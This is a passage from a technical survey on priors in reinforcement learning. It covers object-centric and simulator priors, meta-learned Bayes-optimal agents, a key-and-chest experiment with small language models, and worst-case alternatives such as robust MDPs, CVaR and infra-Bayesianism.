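AXIOM had a large and lasting advantage on Gold and Hunt. On Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to reach the level that AXIOM reached in 10,000, and DreamerV3 made no measurable progress in that time. On Gold, both stayed below AXIOM's level even after 100,000 steps. In these two games the player moves freely around the screen, so it helps a lot if what the agent learns in one place carries over to others. Without merging, AXIOM lost about three quarters of its score on both games.

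Seeking information lowered the agent's score on eight of the ten games, because collisions are informative at first and the agent sought them out. But a higher score doesn't always mean the agent learned more. On Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the version without information gain scored −7 because it gave up trying after a few collisions.

The games suit AXIOM's prior very well because their objects are single-coloured shapes that follow continuous paths and rarely interact, as the prior assumes. The results show how much a nearly correct prior can help, but not how the agent would do in a game that breaks these assumptions.

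Heins and colleagues did test one kind of change, altering either the shapes or the colours of all the objects after 5,000 steps. New shapes did little harm, because AXIOM matched the altered objects to the types it already had. New colours often lowered its score for a while. In Explode, where the player catches bombs, AXIOM created new types for the recoloured player and bombs, and mistook the recoloured enemy for the player. It then had to relearn how these objects behave.

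Because the slots are readable, the researchers could tell the agent to ignore colour when it identified objects. This removed the drop in Explode but made no difference in Hunt or Fruits, where helpful and harmful objects differ only in colour. New colours also lowered DreamerV3's performance in some games. BBF seemed unaffected, perhaps because it had not yet learned much that the change could disrupt.

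The main limitation, as Heins and colleagues acknowledge, is that people had to design the prior. They leave discovering such priors from data to future work, along with Atari games and Minecraft. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) treats AXIOM's modules as parts for larger models.

### Physics as a prior for robots

A robot's designer can often base the prior on a physics simulator. Simulators are wrong in detail, so an agent that considers only simulated worlds is misspecified. For example, if a car model assumes that the tyres never skid, no setting of its mass or steering will describe both slow driving and a sharp turn at speed, and the posterior settles on a compromise.

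Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, avoid this by adding a second term to the prior:

$$h(x) = g(x,\varphi) + \delta(x).$$

Here $x$ is the current state and action, $h(x)$ is the next state, and $g$ is the simulator with unknown parameters $\varphi$, such as mass and length. The simulator's error, $\delta$, has a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over functions that the designer can set to favour small, smooth corrections. The agent trains a set of neural networks to approximate the posterior over $h$. Its predictions stay close to the simulator's except where it has enough data to correct them. Because the prior is over functions, the designer does not have to choose one over network weights, which have no obvious physical meaning.

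With a pendulum, the version without $\delta$ fell behind the full method as data accumulated, because no simulated pendulum had friction or air resistance. In three other simulated systems the two did about equally well, probably because varying $\varphi$ was enough to make up for what the simulator left out.

In the hardest test, a real radio-controlled car had to park in reverse by drifting into place. With the simulator as a prior, the car drove close to the target in its first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth. With a general-purpose prior, it didn't move in the first episode and drove away from the target in the tenth. Across the simulated and real cars, the simulator prior roughly halved the number of episodes needed.

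Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, apply a similar idea to a full-size race car, but without computing a posterior. They train a world model on simulated laps, then mix in data from the target car, lowering the simulated share of the training data from 100% to 50%. Each piece of data is labeled by source, so the model can learn that the simulator and the real car behave differently.

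The planner scores each possible sequence of actions by its predicted reward minus a penalty for uncertainty, which it measures by how much several value estimates disagree. This penalty is the opposite of an exploration bonus, and it suits a race car, which could crash if it tried a corner at full speed just to see what happens.

In simulated racing at Silverstone with low grip, the method's best lap took 117.6 seconds, compared with 125.9 seconds for an earlier method that also combined old and new data. An agent that learned from scratch failed there. On the much simpler Indianapolis track, all three had best laps of about 60 seconds, so the prior made no difference to the final speed. The real car adapted with less than an hour of driving.

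Active inference can also control physical robots. Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, trained a robot arm on demonstrations of people moving balls and a lid between a dish, a pot and a pan. The robot compresses the demonstrations into 64 candidate actions, each lasting about ten seconds. It predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. Evaluating all 64 takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds if the model predicts every small movement in turn.

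The robot succeeded in 70.7% of 164 trials, compared with 24.4% for a standard imitation method. On a simulated benchmark the success rates were much closer, at 37.5% and 34.8%, and the active inference agent never managed to switch the light bulb on or off. Most failures on the real robot came from wrong predictions. For example, the robot would close its gripper on nothing and then move to the right place as if it were holding the ball. The world model also predicted that moving a ball out of an empty pot would make a red ball appear, because no demonstration had shown anyone trying this.

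Fujii and Murata also checked whether the robot would lift the lid to see if a ball was in the pot. It did so only after they lowered the weight on its goal by a factor of a million. They set this weight by hand and didn't test whether looking helped the robot complete a task.

Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, report better results than leading methods on three long household tasks in the Habitat simulator. Their agent needs no training beforehand, but it chooses from ready-made skills. Such systems are hard to compare because active inference has no common benchmark for continuous control. *JAXbounce* (2026) proposes a Pong-like game as one.

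### Learning the prior from many tasks

If nobody knows how to write down the right structure, the agent may be able to learn it from earlier tasks. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, who still considered large problems out of reach for Bayesian methods, had recommended research on priors based on data. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang and colleagues (2016) found a way to learn from earlier tasks without writing down a prior.

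A recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, was trained on a long series of tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. Its activity was reset at the start of each task, but its weights were kept from one task to the next. After training, the weights were frozen, so the network could learn about a new task only through its activity, which depends on everything it has seen and done in that task.

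Training pushes the network towards the highest average reward over the training tasks. The policy with the highest average is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior equal to the training distribution, even though nothing in the procedure applies Bayes' rule. In the earlier choice between a known and an unknown arm with four pulls left, if the unknown arm's rate is uniform across training tasks, training should lead the network to try that arm first, as if it had started from Beta(1,1) and planned ahead. The network would need a lot of practice, because trying the arm gains only 0.033 on average, and distinguishing that gain from luck takes several thousand games with each policy.

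According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a network will closely match the Bayes-optimal agent if it is flexible enough and training finds the best weights. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction and bandit tasks simple enough to solve exactly. The networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from that of the Bayes-optimal agent, and in the bandits their regret was essentially the same as that of the Gittins index. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue, with supporting experiments, that the network's activity serves as a belief state in a POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the task.

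*VariBAD* (Zintgraf et al., 2019) represents the belief explicitly. One network turns the agent's history into an approximate posterior over tasks, and another chooses actions based on the physical state and that posterior, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in a small grid world, and in simulated movement tasks it earned more reward in its first episode than earlier methods did.

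### When the new task is unlike the old ones

A network that has learned the Bayes-optimal policy for its training tasks also has that policy's weaknesses. The earlier bound of $2\epsilon H$ on the loss from a wrong prior still applies, where $\epsilon$ is now the distance between the training distribution and the real one. The agent therefore loses little when $\epsilon$ is small, but under this bound it could lose all of the available reward at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

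Larger changes are a further problem for trained networks, which may not respond sensibly to observations unlike those in their training. An exact Bayesian agent would still apply Bayes' rule to an observation that its prior made very unlikely. Zintgraf and colleagues expect two separate failures when test tasks differ from training tasks. The first network will infer the wrong posterior, and the second won't be able to use a posterior unlike those in its training. They suggest using the model's prediction errors as a warning and training the networks further, but they left both to future work. Wang and colleagues tested their networks on the training distribution or slight modifications of it, so their results don't show how the networks would handle larger changes.

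A safer alternative is to learn only the prior from earlier tasks and leave the updating to Bayes' rule. Simchowitz and colleagues tried this with Thompson sampling on series of bandit tasks whose mean rewards came from the same normal distribution. An agent that estimated the prior's mean and covariance from completed tasks soon overtook one that kept a wrong prior throughout, and in the long run it did as well as an agent with the correct prior. Estimating the covariance improved performance significantly, because the covariance determines how much the agent can learn about the other arms from a result on one arm.

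*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends this approach to MDPs with a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the long-run values of actions in related tasks come from a shared Gaussian prior, and measures regret against a Thompson sampler that is given this prior.

### The key and the chest

Language models also get their expectations from large amounts of earlier data, but nobody knows exactly what prior those data have given them. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a world in which the prior is known. In their text game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and beside it lie a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a fraction $v$ of games the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that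 the rule has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v+(1-v)\,0.2^k}.$$

If 5% of chests have changed, this gives a $\pi$ of 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, the hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds 44%. The best player would therefore try the key twice and, if it failed both times, switch to the hammer.

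The researchers generated 9 million games, with many other obstacles and tools, and trained small language models on them from scratch. The player in these games used Bayes' rule, but instead of always making the better choice, it picked up the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$, which is Thompson sampling with two possible worlds.

The models reproduced the player's beliefs closely, with an average error below two percentage points for common rules. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, they assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. They assigned higher probabilities for rules that changed more often, as they should. For rules that appeared in only 900 games, they changed their probabilities too little after each failure. The models learned by imitating a player that already used Bayes' rule, whereas the networks of Wang and colleagues learned only from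 rewards.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The models' choices moved towards the better option after both one failure and two, even though this training might have made them more stubborn, because the key earns most of the rewards. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. The training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

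### When the right action is too rare to learn

The result changed when the training games rarely showed the right switch. The researchers replaced most of the Bayesian player's games with those of a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and reward training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. Much like the agent that believes arm B is poor and keeps pulling arm A, the models almost never took the action that would have corrected them.

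Learning was nearly all or nothing. The researchers tested nine rules in each of 210 runs. The model learned to switch tools on none of the rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on only some in 19. In successful runs, it seems to learn a general habit of trying the other tool. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one rule during reward training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

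Which runs succeed depends on how the training method learns. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the group teaches nothing. If a single attempt has probability $q$ of switching at the right time and winning, a group of $N$ attempts includes at least one such win with probability

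$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers can calculate before reward training begins. When that number was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. At about 35, half the runs did, and at about 80, nine in ten did.

This explains why large groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. In groups of 256, 102,400 attempts cover 400 problems. Only about 20 of these have a changed rule, so a run can't have many more than 20 successful groups, and 1 of 10 runs succeeded. In groups of 4, the same number of attempts covers 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed rule, and 9 of 10 runs succeeded. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, still in groups of 256, raised the number of successful runs from 1 to all 10.

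More training also made it possible to learn a switch that had looked unlearnable. At 1 in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times the usual training, almost exactly as predicted from the count. Restarting from the original model made results worse because it lost the progress towards the first few successes.

The threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training method. The number of successful groups remained the best predictor across twelve changes to the method and model size, but the threshold moved. A lower learning rate could double or triple it. All the models were small, with at most 85 million parameters.

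After a single failure, the final version of OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, switched tools 95% of the time when its prior for the usual tool was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. The researchers couldn't test reward training on this model because it won only 60% of games in which the usual tool worked and lost nearly all the others by giving replies that weren't valid moves.

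## Should the agent stop maximising expected utility under a single prior?

Earlier tasks, physics simulators and hand-built structure can all improve a prior, but none guarantees a good one. Some researchers therefore want to change how the agent makes decisions. When an agent that maximises expected utility under a single prior does badly, the cause could be the maximising or the prior.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

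Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average. The agent picks that action, expects 1.54 and gets 0. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The overestimate grows as the agent compares more actions, averaging 3.24 with 1,000 actions and 4.86 with a million.

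When all the actions are equally good, the agent gets less than it estimated but loses nothing by its choice. Suppose instead that one action has a known value of 1, and nine others have uncertain estimates but are each actually worth 0. About 79% of the time, at least one of the nine estimates will be above 1, and the agent will choose an action worth 0 over the one worth 1.

A correct prior removes this bias. Suppose the true values of the ten actions vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's prior matches this. Half the variance in the estimates is then noise, so Bayes' rule moves each estimate halfway to the prior mean of 0. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18, so the agent expects an average of 1.09 from that action, which matches the average it gets. If its prior assumed a standard deviation of 3 instead, it would keep 90% of each estimate and expect 1.96, but it would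 still get only 1.09. It would typically prefer this action to one it knew to be worth 1.5.

Maximising expected utility is harmless if the agent's beliefs are right, but it exaggerates any errors in them. One can either improve the prior or choose a decision rule that relies on it less.

### The case for keeping one prior

The traditional defence of a single prior is that an agent without one makes inconsistent choices. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and another 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it lands tails. If it buys both, it spends 1.20 and receives 1 whichever way the coin lands. Coherence arguments generalise this example by showing that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some prior.

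Wald's complete class theorem leads to a similar conclusion without any betting. If there are finitely many possible environments, any policy that can't be improved in one environment without doing worse in another is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A cautious rule that meets this condition therefore makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent with some more pessimistic prior, and no cautious rule can beat every Bayesian agent in all environments.

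Defenders of the single prior can also point out that a better prior would have prevented each of the failures described so far, while the agent went on maximising expected reward. The monopolist needed a hypothesis in which sales come in runs, and the agent on the frozen lake needed one in which the frisbee moves. The agent with a dogmatic prior needed to give less weight to hell.

But coherence doesn't determine which prior the agent should have. An agent can be coherent and still be certain of something false, and in most of these examples the designer would have learned which hypothesis was missing only after the agent had failed. Not everyone accepts the consistency conditions, either. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that other natural axioms, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, lead instead to a set of priors and a worst-case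 rule.

### An agent smaller than its world

A deeper objection is that no adequate prior exists for some agents. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) argue that an agent can't use an exact model of an environment that takes more computation than the agent has. The real world is such an environment, because it contains the agent itself and may contain other, more complex agents. The agent's hypothesis class then can't include the truth, which is called non-realizability. This problem is part of embedded agency, the study of agents as parts of their own environments.

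The difficulty arises even in a game between two players. Suppose Alice and Bob each try to learn the other's strategy, and each considers only strategies in some class. As Kosoy and Pathak explain, a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's prior is misspecified because it excludes what she is doing. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that avoids this, and reflective oracles have solved only part of it.

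*Against strong bayesianism* adds that an ideal Bayesian, which would have to simulate every possible universe, differs from a limited reasoner in kind, not just in scale. The post compares it to a gigantic table listing the best response to every input, which would act perfectly without thinking. One reader replied by comparing the ideal Bayesian to the Carnot engine, an abstract description of a maximally efficient heat engine. The reader said that knowing the description of an ideal reasoner doesn't automatically improve anyone's thinking, but that the description is somewhat useful as a target for people who want to work around the flaws in human reasoning.

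Whether non-realizability matters in practice depends on how large the model's errors are and how long they accumulate. If its predictions are off by at most 0.001 in total variation at each step, its probabilities for ten-step histories are off by at most 0.01. Over 1,000 steps the same bound reaches 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so it no longer limits the error.

The usual remedy in learning theory is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and ensures only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best policy on some list. Kosoy and Pathak consider this mostly hopeless for reinforcement learning. In bandits, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies on the list, so a list of a million policies multiplies it by 1,000.

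### One decision under several rules

Suppose the delivery robot has ten deliveries left. Its usual route earns 0.5 per delivery, or 5 in all. A new lift would earn 0.9 per delivery, or 9 in all, if it is reliable. If it is faulty, the robot gets stuck on the first trip and earns nothing. The robot's prior assigns a 60% probability to the lift being reliable, so the expected total from taking it is 5.4, and the Bayesian robot takes it.

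The designer doesn't trust the 60% and would accept any figure from 20% to 80%. A maximin rule chooses the action with the best worst case over this set of priors. At 20%, the lift is worth only 1.8, so the robot stays on its usual route.

Minimax regret instead minimises the largest possible regret. Compared with knowing the truth, the robot's regret is 5 if it takes a faulty lift and 4 if it avoids a reliable one, so if it has to choose outright, it again stays on its route. If it can randomise, it does better by taking the lift with probability 4/9, which makes its expected regret 2.22 whether the lift is faulty or reliable.

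A risk-averse agent keeps its single prior but gives extra weight to bad results. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the probability. If that share is half, it consists of the 40% chance of a faulty lift and 10 points of the 60% chance of a reliable one. The reliable lift therefore has a weight of 10/50, or 0.2, and the average is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the robot keeps to its route. This equals the worst case over the set of priors because averaging over only the worst half can at most double the probability of a faulty lift, from 40% to 80%.

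The table gives the robot's average total reward for three true probabilities of a reliable lift.

| Rule | Takes the lift | True probability 60% | 20% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, prior of 60% | Always | 5.40 | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| Worst case over priors from 20% to 80% | Never | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Minimax regret, randomised | 44% of the time | 5.18 | 3.58 | 5.98 |
| CVaR of the worst half, prior of 60% | Never | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

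If the original prior was right, the two rules that never take the lift lose 0.4, or about 7%, and the randomised rule loses 0.22. If the true figure is 20%, the first two save 3.2 and the randomised rule saves 1.78. A Bayesian robot with a prior below 5/9 would also have stayed on its usual route, as we would expect from Wald's theorem.

### Caution when the agent can learn

Now suppose a faulty lift is merely slow and earns 0.3 per delivery, and one trip shows which kind it is. A robot that tries the lift once earns 9 if it is reliable and 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8 if it isn't. Under the 60% prior, trying the lift earns 7.32 on average, compared with 5 from the usual route. A robot that considers priors from 20% to 80% also tries it, because even at 20% the average is 5.64. A robot that considers only the worst possible lift refuses, since 4.8 is less than 5, and so gives up an average of 2.32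 under the 60% prior to avoid a possible loss of 0.2.

A robust MDP can be more cautious still. The designer gives a set $U(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and the agent plans with

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{T\in U(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The minimum in the equation lets an imaginary opponent choose the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. If the set allows the lift to be slow on any trip, the robot will not use it even after nine fast trips, because the equation does not shrink the set as data arrive.

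Pessimism also compounds when robust planning assumes the worst case separately for each unknown probability. Suppose a route has ten doors, and each opens with a probability somewhere between 0.8 and 1. If those probabilities are independent and average 0.9, the robot gets through all ten doors 35% of the time. Robust planning uses 0.8 for every door, which gives only 11%.

In risk-averse Bayes-adaptive planning, the agent still learns and plans over hyperstates, as a Bayes-optimal agent does, but it maximises the CVaR of its total reward. This protects it against bad luck and bad environments, while still letting it value information that makes later choices safer. In the slow-lift example, an agent that maximises its average reward over the worst half of outcomes makes the trial, but one that uses the worst 40% does not. CVaR has to apply to the total reward, because an agent that took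 the worst half separately at each of ten steps could multiply the probability it assigns to a bad sequence by up to 1,024.

This protection still depends on the prior, because a hypothesis with zero probability contributes nothing to any share of the worst outcomes, however small.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to combine worst-case planning with learning. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian one may fix some properties of the world and leave the rest open. Diffractor and Kosoy give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. An agent can learn and use this pattern without assigning probabilities to the remaining bits.

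In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed set of probability distributions that is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Economists call the uncertainty within such a set Knightian, after Frank Knight, because the agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in it. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, as if the distribution were chosen by an opponent, whom Diffractor and Kosoy call Murphy.

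The agent can still have a prior over several such hypotheses and learn which of them hold. The truth only has to belong to one of the sets, and doesn't need a hypothesis of its own. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a reinforcement learning example in which each hypothesis assigns a recommended action to each state and sets a minimum for the expected value of that action's reward plus a score for the next state. The hypothesis places no constraints on the results of other actions.

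*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) motivates the approach with a thought experiment called Dutch-booking Bayesians. Bob may bet on the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. He wins 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, so any bet seems to be worth 0.05 on average. But Omega, who can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, chooses which question to ask. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so Omega can make him lose three bets in four, for an average loss of 0.475 per bet. An infra-Bayesian agent that makes no assumption about how Omega chooses takes this possibility into account and declines to bet.

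A Bayesian could also learn to stop betting if his prior included the hypothesis that he wins only a quarter of his bets. If he gave that hypothesis a probability of 1%, and gave the other 99% to the ordinary hypothesis that he wins half, he would stop after about 18 rounds on average. But he has to think of the hypothesis in advance, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent only has to leave the chance of winning unspecified.

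Infra-Bayesianism also covers predictors that respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains a large prize only if a predictor expected the agent to leave a transparent box behind. Diffractor and Kosoy include every possible prediction in the set, and give the agent infinite reward if it acts against the prediction. Murphy minimises the agent's reward, so he always chooses a correct prediction, and the agent does best by leaving the transparent box.

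### Updating without abandoning the plan

Worst-case agents have trouble with updating because the worst environment before an observation may not be the worst one after it. Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

- In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
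- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

If the agent always says "tails", it earns an average of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. If it always names the side that came up, it earns 1 and 0.25. The first policy has a better worst case than any other deterministic policy.

Now the coin lands heads. Heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so updating each in the ordinary way favours neither. Either answer could now earn 1 or 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

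The solution is for the agent to count what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" in that case would have added 0.5 to its average in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. With these amounts included, saying "heads" now is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so it again has the better worst case.

An infra-Bayesian agent therefore stores more than probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$ and value a reward function $f$ by

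$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $b$ is the reward from branches that can no longer happen. After heads, Copy and Reverse Heads both have $\lambda=0.5$, but $b$ is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. The update then rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If the set has only one member, this procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. In that case, Aryal and colleagues' agent made the same choices as a Bayesian one in tests on four ordinary bandits.

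### What the guarantees promise

Infra-Bayesian regret has a modest benchmark. Let $v_h(x)$ be the lowest average reward that arm $x$ can give under hypothesis $h$, and let $V_h$ be the highest of these values over all arms. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the regret over $T$ steps is

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Suppose the true hypothesis says only that arm A yields at least 0.6 on average and arm B at least 0.5. An agent with low regret averages nearly 0.6 per step or more, even if the actual rewards follow a pattern too complex for any of its hypotheses. But if B really yields 0.9, the agent can stay with A forever and have no regret, because regret is measured against the 0.6 guaranteed under the hypothesis.

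Kosoy and Pathak prove such a guarantee for bandits in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. An adversary may choose any outcome distribution that satisfies the equations. The agent knows how rewards depend on outcomes but doesn't know which equations are true.

The agent starts by assuming that the adversary can produce only a narrow range of average outcomes. It pulls the arm with the best worst case within that range, and keeps pulling it while the average outcome stays close enough to the range. When the average strays too far, the agent widens the range to include it and chooses again. The agent is optimistic about the range but assumes the worst outcome within it. It never needs to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

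An early version of the algorithm used blocks of fixed length, and its regret grew as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to $\sqrt T$ by ending a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that lowers the regret over a million steps from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can do better than $\sqrt T$, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

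Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for a wider range of problems, including small tabular MDPs, but don't give efficient algorithms for them. None of these results removes the danger of traps. Ordinary environments are a special case of infra-Bayesian hypotheses, so an agent that can't tell heaven from hell without trying one of them still has no safe way to learn which is which.

### A trap with two arms

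Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 70% arm also occasionally gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 70% arm, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the arm with the highest expected reward at each step.

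| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 |

Judging from the reported regrets, each run had 100 pulls, and the trap went off on about 1% of pulls of the trapped arm. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulled that arm about 64 times, and only a catastrophe was likely to change its beliefs quickly. Thompson sampling did little better, with a median regret of 595.2.

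In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm on nearly every pull. The medians don't reflect the rare risky worlds. With those worlds included, the same figures imply that the Bayesian agent would still lose less, about 6.5 per run on average compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

Both kinds of world are in the Bayesian agent's hypothesis class, so the experiment doesn't test non-realizability. The agent's prior gives them the wrong weights, and a modest correction would fix that. Once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, it should avoid that arm if it assigns a risky world a probability above about 4%. A Bayesian agent with a 5% prior on a risky world would therefore have made much the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent in both settings.

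### Robust active inference

Researchers in active inference have also begun to account for worst cases. *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that protects the agent against differences between the environment it trained in and the one it faces. *Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots that combines this protection with learning the dynamics and rewards.

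Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, consider errors in the generative model, which in their setting can describe how the agent wants the world to behave. The designer supplies a model $\bar q$ and a radius $\eta$, and the agent prepares for any model $q$ with $D(q\,\|\,\bar q)\le\eta$. It chooses action $u$ with a probability proportional to

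$$q_0(u)\,\exp\big(-C(u)-D_{\max}(u)\big),$$

where $q_0$ is a reference policy and $C(u)$ is the action's expected cost. $D_{\max}(u)$ is the largest divergence between the action's real results and any model in the set. If two actions are otherwise equal but their worst divergences are 0.5 and 1.5, the agent chooses the first 2.7 times as often.

Finding $D_{\max}$ is a non-convex problem, so a search can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo give an algorithm with a convergence guarantee and demonstrate it by swinging up a simulated pendulum. This one experiment gives little evidence of how the method would compare with a robust MDP, or with a reward-maximising agent that had a better model.

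### Who chooses the set?

All the worst-case methods replace the choice of a prior with the choice of a set, which can matter just as much. In the example of the lift that traps the robot, lowering the probability of a reliable lift from 60% to 55% changes the decision. The divergence between those two beliefs is only about 0.005, so even a tiny radius makes the robot refuse the lift. The radius would have to be 0.335 to include a probability of 20%, and the designer can't derive the right radius from the mathematics.

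A set can also be too wide for the agent to learn anything. Suppose an arm has succeeded seven times in ten, and the agent considers every Beta prior whose pseudo-counts add up to 2. Its estimates of the arm's success rate range from 0.58 to 0.75. If the pseudo-counts add up to 20, they range from 0.23 to 0.90. With no limit on the total, they cover everything between 0 and 1, whatever the data. Philosophers study such sets as imprecise probabilities, and disagree about how to update them. One rule, Alpha Cut, discards the distributions that gave the evidence too low a probability, but *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (2025) finds that it has its own problems and that other rules are more promising.

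Caution can also make an agent miss a sure gain. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. One ticket pays 1 if the next ball is red, another pays 1 if it is black, and each costs 0.40. In the worst case either ticket alone loses 0.40, so a maximin agent that considers them one at a time refuses both. Buying both guarantees a profit of 0.20. The agent avoids this mistake if it knows both offers are coming and plans for them together, which is one reason infra-Bayesians evaluate whole policies.

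Aryal and colleagues defend similarly inflexible behaviour in another test. One arm gives a reward between 30% and 70% of the time, the other between 40% and 80%, and an unknown mechanism can reset both rates at every step. Their agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a reward rate of at least 40%, even if the first keeps giving more rewards. This is right if an adversary sets the rates, but wasteful if the rates are fixed. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also start with the second arm.

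Computation is the other obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm requires the arms and the outcomes each to form a ball. If the outcomes are instead probability distributions over a list of possibilities, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Some other small changes have the same effect. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where learning is hard even though planning is easy. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems with a single state and a short list of hypotheses.
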